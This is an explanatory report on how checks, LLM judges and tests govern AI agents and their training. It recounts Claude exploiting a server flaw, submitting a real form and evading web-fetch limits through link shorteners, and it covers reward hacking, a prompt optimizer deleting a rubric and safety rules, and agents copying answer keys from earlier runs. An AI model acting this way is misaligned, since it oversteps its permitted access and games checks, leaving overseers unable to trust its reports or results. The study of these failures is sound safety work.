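if amount > 10,000, then number of valid signatures ≥ 2.

A monitor can enforce this rule, and a computer can prove that no larger payment will go out with fewer than two signatures. But if one manager signs twice, the payment passes. The policy's author meant two different people and saw no need to say so. A reader of the formal rule could also easily overlook the omission, because the rule closely resembles the original sentence.

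Writing the policy as code by hand avoids the model's errors, but the author can still make mistakes. Tether's developers note that practical policies for SELinux, a security system for the Linux operating system, took about five years of work. For their own policy, they had a language model propose rules, tested the rules on recorded runs, and checked whether the invariants still held. Separate invariants are useful because a person can read seven short statements more easily than 24 rules with exceptions. If a rule contradicts an invariant, the proof fails and the developers learn that one of the two is wrong, but the proof still succeeds if the same misunderstanding affects both.

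Testing a rule on examples can expose errors made in translating it from a written policy. The finance department could write down some payments that the policy should block, including one with two signatures from the same manager, and check whether the translated rule blocks them. These tests would still miss errors in cases that nobody thought of. When a rule depends on facts that only a model can estimate, probabilistic verification can bound the risk of breaking the rule, but that bound also assumes that the rule matches the policy.

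### Anthropic cuts off the internet

In October 2026, Anthropic chose a simpler limit for its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude did things on the live internet that it shouldn't have. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the security incidents it had reported in July and September.

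Claude could use a shortened link to reach the page it wanted because the tool's limits tested the web address rather than the page it led to. Anthropic could have added a rule against link shorteners, but an agent that found one way around the limits might well find another.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations. *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (Europa Press, 2026) adds that the restriction will last until Anthropic can guarantee control of its agents. Without a connection, a test can't submit a form to a real agency, even if a judge would have missed the danger. But Anthropic can't use those tests to observe how Claude behaves on the live web, where its customers use it.

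## Checks and judges in training and automated improvement

When a judge misjudges one of an agent's commands, the mistake affects that command but doesn't change the agent. But developers also use checks and judges to train models and to choose between versions of a prompt. Both processes reinforce whatever gets a good verdict, so if a check or judge wrongly approves a rare behavior, it can become the system's usual behavior.

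### How selection finds rare mistakes

Suppose the finance department trains its agent by rewarding every payment request that an LLM judge approves. For some invoices the agent can't find the matching order, and the judge rightly rejects nearly all of those requests. But once in 1,000 attempts the agent happens to write that the chief financial officer has already verified the invoice, and the judge always approves requests that say this. The judge would seem almost perfect in a test on ordinary requests.

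Now suppose each round of training doubles the odds of an approved response relative to a rejected one. The odds that the agent uses the phrase start at 1 to 999. After ten rounds they are 1,024 to 999, so the agent uses the phrase about half the time, and after 20 rounds it does so 99.9% of the time. Training has changed which cases the judge receives, so an average error rate measured before training no longer applies, even if it had a conformal guarantee.

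Mistakes that follow no pattern do much less harm. Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that an evaluator accepts and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, a correct answer earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. The difference is

*J* = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻.

As long as *J* is positive, correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones, and training moves in the right direction, though more slowly. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of such errors. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which makes *J* only 0.2. The model still reached 72% on a math test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were right. A different model collapsed when 30% of the rewards were reversed, so the formula is only a rough guide.

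In another study, the checker wrongly rewarded any answer that contained the word "python". The model's final arithmetic accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. A similar flaw that worked only half the time did not cause this damage, because the trick no longer brought more reward than solving the problem. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm depends less on how often an evaluator is wrong than on whether the model can find the error and reproduce it. Most of their evidence comes from small models, and 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

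### DeepSeek-R1 and verifiable rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a score called a reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. The reward can come from a fixed rule or from a reward model, which is trained to predict which answers people prefer or consider correct. A model is reward hacking when it earns more reward without getting better at the task.

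*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) made fixed rules the best-known way to train models to reason. For the first version, R1-Zero, the Chinese company DeepSeek used a program that checked the model's final answers to math problems against known answers, or ran its code on test cases. Another rule rewarded the model for using the required format. DeepSeek did not use reward models for these tasks because it had seen that they were vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes a lot of computing power. R1-Zero's accuracy on a difficult math competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

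For each question, DeepSeek's method samples 16 answers and compares each reward *r* with the others in the group:

advantage = (*r* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct, each correct one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from.

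No rule can determine whether an essay is helpful, so DeepSeek used reward models for general requests when training the full R1 model. It added them only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because it had found that longer training on preference scores could lead to reward hacking.

### What rules reject and what models accept

In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared rules with learned verifiers on the same math problems. They first tested three widely used rule-based programs on answers from a strong reasoning model. At least 99% of the answers each program accepted were correct. But the simplest program, which mostly matches text, rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and the other two rejected 7% to 8%. One program marked 45° wrong because the answer key had π/4. On questions from science and other fields, the three programs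 rejected 42% to 65% of the correct answers.

The researchers then added a language model to recheck answers that the rules had rejected, which is a form of clearance. When this second judge was a small, general-purpose model, the trained model averaged 57.3% on six math benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when only the rules gave rewards.

Huang and colleagues next trained the second judge to verify answers. On a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected, it now recognized 62% of the correct ones, up from 49%, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But it was a worse source of rewards. After about 450 rounds of training, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's grades for the same model's answers fell steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish. The rules rejected these answers, but the judge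 accepted them, and its decision determined the reward.

This is good evidence that accuracy on a fixed test set doesn't predict how a judge will hold up in training, but weaker evidence that an unexploited judge is safe. The general-purpose judge had also accepted meaningless symbols in about 24% of the researchers' own attacks. The model in training never exploited this weakness, but the researchers suspect a stronger model would.

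A judge that gave its verdict without first writing out its reasoning did much better. The main kinds of attack fooled it about 1% of the time or less, and in a training run its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's. Huang and colleagues suggest that written reasoning gives an attacker more to manipulate. If so, telling judges to reason before answering, which makes many of them more accurate, may also make them easier to exploit.

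Later work has strengthened the case for learned verifiers in some areas. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared a rule-based program with 13 model-based verifiers on 168 cases and trained models with each kind of reward. A strong model-based verifier mattered most when the answers were hard to check, such as formulas and other complex objects.

### Fixed rules can be exploited too

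The math rules were hard to exploit because they tested almost exactly what the developers wanted, a correct final answer. A fixed rule that tests something slightly different lacks this protection. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, using a setting where they could calculate the true reward for every answer.

The model had to explain decisions made by access policies like those that decide whether an agent may use a tool. Each policy takes ten facts about a request, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role, and allows or blocks it. The model had to cite the facts behind each decision. Because the facts can combine in only 124,416 ways, a program could work out exactly which facts had determined the decision. The true reward was high when an explanation cited those facts and no others.

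The researchers then trained models on flawed versions of this reward. One version checked only whether the cited facts were sufficient to determine the decision. Citing extra facts can't make a sufficient explanation insufficient, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one late example, it cited eight facts when three had determined the decision. The flawed reward ended at 0.940, while the true reward fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true reward to an average of 0.871. The padding arose without a learned judge, because the deterministic rule checked sufficiency correctly but didn't check whether each cited fact was needed.

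Another version rewarded the correct decision and ignored the reasons. The model nearly always got the decision right, so all its answers earned the same reward, and it learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps. The researchers also found that an outdated policy that lacked one rule gave the wrong decision for 10% of all combinations.

An LLM judge did no harm in this experiment, but its task was narrow. It only identified the facts cited in each explanation, and exact code calculated the reward from its answer. The experiment used small models, and although padding lowered the true reward in all ten repetitions, the amount of damage varied a lot.

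Developers usually have no exact reward to compare with. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, proved that what a developer can observe during training is not, in general, enough to detect which wrong answers the verifier accepts. The reward can rise whether the model is improving or exploiting the verifier's errors. They propose auditing some answers by other means and using the results to correct the training. This can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers if the correction is strong enough to outweigh the effect of the flawed reward.

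### HERO: a score that ranks only within groups

When every answer to a hard question is wrong, a rule-based check scores them all the same, even though some are closer to right than others. A reward model can rank them, but simply adding its score to the check's result could place a persuasive wrong answer above a correct one. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) introduces HERO, a method designed to prevent this.

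HERO first divides the answers to a question into those that pass the rule and those that fail. Within each group, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1. If *s* is the rescaled score, the reward is

−α + 2α*s* for an answer that fails the rule,

(1 − β) + 2β*s* for an answer that passes.

The constants α and β limit how far the reward model can shift an answer's reward. With both at 0.05, failing answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05, and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05. Suppose two answers fail with raw scores of 2 and 6, and two pass with scores of 1 and 5. The reward model alone would rank the failing answer with a score of 6 first. Under HERO, the failing answers earn −0.05 and 0.05, and the passing ones earn 0.95 and 1.05. The best failing answer earns α and the worst passing answer earns 1 − β, so every pass outranks every failure whenever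 α + β is less than 1. HERO then multiplies all the rewards for a question by the same weight, between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the reward model's scores vary more. This doesn't change the order of the answers.

Tao and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter model on three sets of problems. The table gives the average percentage correct on easy-to-check and hard-to-check test problems.

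| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Rule only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

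HERO did best in every row. Replacing the reward model with one ten times larger made little difference, which suggests that the gains came from the way HERO combines the two signals. When training started from a weaker model, HERO also did best in all six comparisons, leading the better of the other two methods by 2.0 to 5.6 points. The largest lead in the table, 9.2 points, depends on an LLM judge, because GPT-4o graded the hard-to-check answers.

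On easy-to-check problems, the ranges worked best with a width of 0.05. On mixed problems, where the rule wrongly rejects more answers, a width of 0.1 or 0.2 was better, and still wider ranges did slightly worse.

HERO's ordering protects correct answers, but if every answer to a question fails, the reward model alone determines which ones training reinforces. If that model scores gibberish highly, training would reinforce gibberish. A small α may not help much, because DeepSeek's formula divides by the group's standard deviation, which would scale even tiny differences back up to full size.

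Two later methods also give the hard check priority over a model's scores. In *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a coding agent compares its own attempts. The resulting scores rank attempts only within the passing and failing groups, so every passing attempt still earns more than every failing one. *VeriGate* (2026) combines a rule with a model that scores individual reasoning steps. It reports better results from separating the two with a gate than from adding them together with a fixed weight.

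### PROCTOR and the deleted rubric

Optimization pressure can arise without training a model's parameters. Many developers instead have one language model rewrite another's instructions, run the new version, and keep it if it scores better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes months of running such loops, mostly for contract review.

One early loop was meant to improve an LLM judge that rated code from 1 to 5. The loop measured the judge's average error against reference ratings, and that error started at 0.96. The optimizer replaced the whole scoring rubric with a placeholder. Without a rubric, the judge returned text that the software couldn't read, so the software silently filled in a 3 each time. The original judge had given too many 4s and 5s, so a constant 3 was closer to the reference ratings. The error fell to 0.92, and the loop selected the version with no rubric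 as the best one. After the optimizer proposed the change, every step of the selection was automatic and followed a fixed rule.

In another case, agents that reviewed contracts passed all 47 test cases by copying the expected answers from files left by earlier runs. The pass rate was 68.1% without access to those files. Wahi discovered the cheating because one test case had a faulty answer key, which required the agent to report an ordinary period as a serious violation. No honest review would do that, so a perfect score was suspicious. Wahi now deliberately includes cases that an honest review cannot pass.

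PROCTOR, the system that Wahi built in response, divides the work among several models. One diagnoses failures, another proposes a change to the prompt, and a third, called the Teacher, reviews the proposal. None of them can apply a change. Let *S* be the current prompt, *p* the proposed change and *S* ⊕ *p* the prompt with the change made. *M*(*p*) is 1 if the change passes all the mechanical checks, *T*(*p*) is 1 if the Teacher approves, and *R* is the share of training cases passed. PROCTOR applies the change only if

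*M*(*p*) = 1 and *T*(*p*) = 1,

and keeps it only if

*R*(*S* ⊕ *p*) ≥ *R*(*S*).

The first condition is that a change must pass the mechanical checks, and the Teacher cannot override a failure. These checks limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and test whether the prompt still has the right format.

The second condition is needed because the Teacher only reads a change and can't tell what it will do. In about 50 rounds, Wahi counted 13 rejections and reversals. Six were changes that the Teacher approved but that lowered the pass rate, in one case from 88.9% to 33.3%. The 13 include the deleted rubric, which by Wahi's account the automatic checks missed and only a human audit caught.

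*R* is also only partly a hard check. It compares two pass rates by a fixed rule, but in some of the test suites an LLM judge decides which cases pass. One optimizer found that a judge favored certain legal terms and instructed the agent to use them in every explanation. The pass rate for reasoning rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent got no better at finding problems in contracts. Such a change easily satisfies the second condition.

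Wahi lists three kinds of failure that have no deterministic fix. In one, a judge failed an agent for not mentioning a stray semicolon, even though the agent had correctly reported an illegal three-year contract term. In another, a judge rejected a correct explanation because its wording differed from the reference. Wahi considers judges' tendency to be too generous only partly solved. One judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that contained real passwords and hid all its errors, and praised the hiding as defensive programming.

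Four rounds of rewriting the judge's rubric with clearer definitions and stricter rules did not raise its agreement with the reference ratings above the original 46.3%. Making the judge write its reasons before its score then raised agreement to 51.9%, or 28 of 54 programs instead of 25. These results come from single runs, so they are weak evidence for a general rule about judges.

### When the recorded answer is wrong

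In the most important case for choosing between checks and judges, the learned system gave correct answers that contradicted the recorded labels. Human reviewers had marked contract clauses as acceptable or not, and a program converted their notes into labels. If the notes lacked a particular piece of text, the program labeled the clause acceptable, even when the reviewer's comment described a violation.

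One contract with this kind of label lacked tax clauses that the law required. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the evaluation counted the report as a false alarm. To fix this, the optimizer deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions. The agent then scored higher but no longer caught a real violation.

PROCTOR's acceptance rule would not reliably prevent this. Deleting a few rules can pass every mechanical check, and the pass rate goes up because *R* uses the same wrong labels. Holding back some cases for a final test doesn't help if the same program labeled them. Only the Teacher might withhold approval, since a language model may have learned that the tax clauses are mandatory, but Wahi trusts the Teacher's approval less than any other part of the system.

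As with Horizon, the comparison was exact but the recorded figure was false. Unlike Horizon's errors, which stayed in the accounts, this one spread into the agent's instructions and would have affected every later contract. The reviewer's own comment already contained the evidence needed to catch it. Before an optimizer acts on disagreements between an agent and the labels, a person could read the original notes for a sample of them. The sample should include cases where the label supports deleting a safety rule, because mistakes there would do the most harm.

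### Eleven decoys

Wang and Kong (2026), in *Local-First RSI*, tested a deterministic gate and an LLM judge on the same proposed changes. Their system ran entirely on one laptop. One small model rewrote the instructions that another small model followed to condense text without losing certain facts and rules. The deterministic gate searched each condensed text for the required items and kept new instructions only if a statistical test showed an improvement. The LLM judge, a 32-billion-parameter model, rated the condensed texts from 0 to 10.

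In each of three runs, the researchers mixed one genuine improvement with several decoys, which were instructions written to raise a judge's rating without improving the results. Some produced flattering language, and others repeated words from the judge's rubric. The deterministic gate kept the genuine improvement all three times and none of the 11 decoys. The judge kept eight decoys and never chose the genuine improvement. In the first run, the genuine improvement raised the true score, which has a maximum of 2, by 1.07, while the judge's rating fell slightly. The flattering decoy raised the true score by only 0.13 but raised the judge's rating by 3.

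This was a very small test, with one type of task and a judge much weaker than the best current models. The 11 decoys came from only five styles, since the researchers reused three of them in every run. The comparison also favored the deterministic gate, because the search for required items that it used also defined what counted as a genuine improvement. A gate that measures the true score should beat one that estimates it. The result is still useful for developers who have such a measure and are considering a judge instead. It doesn't help when they have no such measure, or when the search misses something important, such as whether the condensed text makes sense.

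A strict gate can also stop progress. In earlier versions of the system, the deterministic gate accepted none of the proposed changes for 30 rounds, although many were improvements on average. Some texts were much harder to condense than others, and this variation hid the gains. Comparing the old and new instructions on the same texts, with a finer-grained score, solved the problem.

### Tests that accept wrong code

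Software tests are the most widely used hard checks for coding agents, both in training and in benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark, has 500 real problems from software projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code), which counts as correct if it passes the project's tests.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote stronger tests for half of these problems. They looked for code that the existing tests never ran, and created plausible but wrong patches to see which ones passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches from the 30 best agents, or about one in five. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. Gupta and Joshi describe an automated attacker that deliberately searched for patches that were known to be wrong but would still pass the tests. It found one for 28.5% of the problems it tried.

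Stronger tests can also reject good code. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out that Yu and colleagues first had to repair or remove new tests for 53 of the 500 problems because they checked for details of one particular solution. It also describes OpenAI's review of 138 problems on which models had given inconsistent results. At least six experienced engineers examined each problem, and they found tests that required a specific implementation or features that were not in the problem description. An agent trained on such tests would learn to guess what the original programmer did.

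Some faults are hard for any short test to catch. Wahi's judge gave 4 out of 5 to a program that reserved memory in a loop and never released it. An expert gave the same program 1 out of 5 because it would crash under sustained use, though it could still pass a test that ran for a few seconds.

Weak tests don't always damage training. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small coding model on the same problems with either the original tests or a much larger set. On new problems, the two versions differed by only 0.2 percentage points, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. According to Gupta and Joshi, the weak tests did inflate the reward during training by more than eight points. This inflation probably did little harm because each weak test accepted different mistakes, so the model had no single trick to learn. The effect of shared mistakes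 may not be simple, though, because *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) reports that errors shared across problems can suppress reward hacking as well as amplify it. A larger model, or one that can edit the tests, might also find tricks that Zhang's model did not.

Judges can help repair tests. For *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), researchers had models from two families examine patches that had passed the existing tests, without showing them those tests or the reference solution. When the researchers confirmed that a patch was wrong by finding an input on which it failed, they turned that input into a new test. They kept the test only if the reference solution passed it, along with every patch that the models had not marked as wrong. This produced 493 new tests for 143 problems. The researchers used the models' opinions to choose which patches to investigate, and ran the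 code to determine whether a patch was wrong. The method can't find a bug that is also in the reference solution, because any test that exposed it would be discarded.
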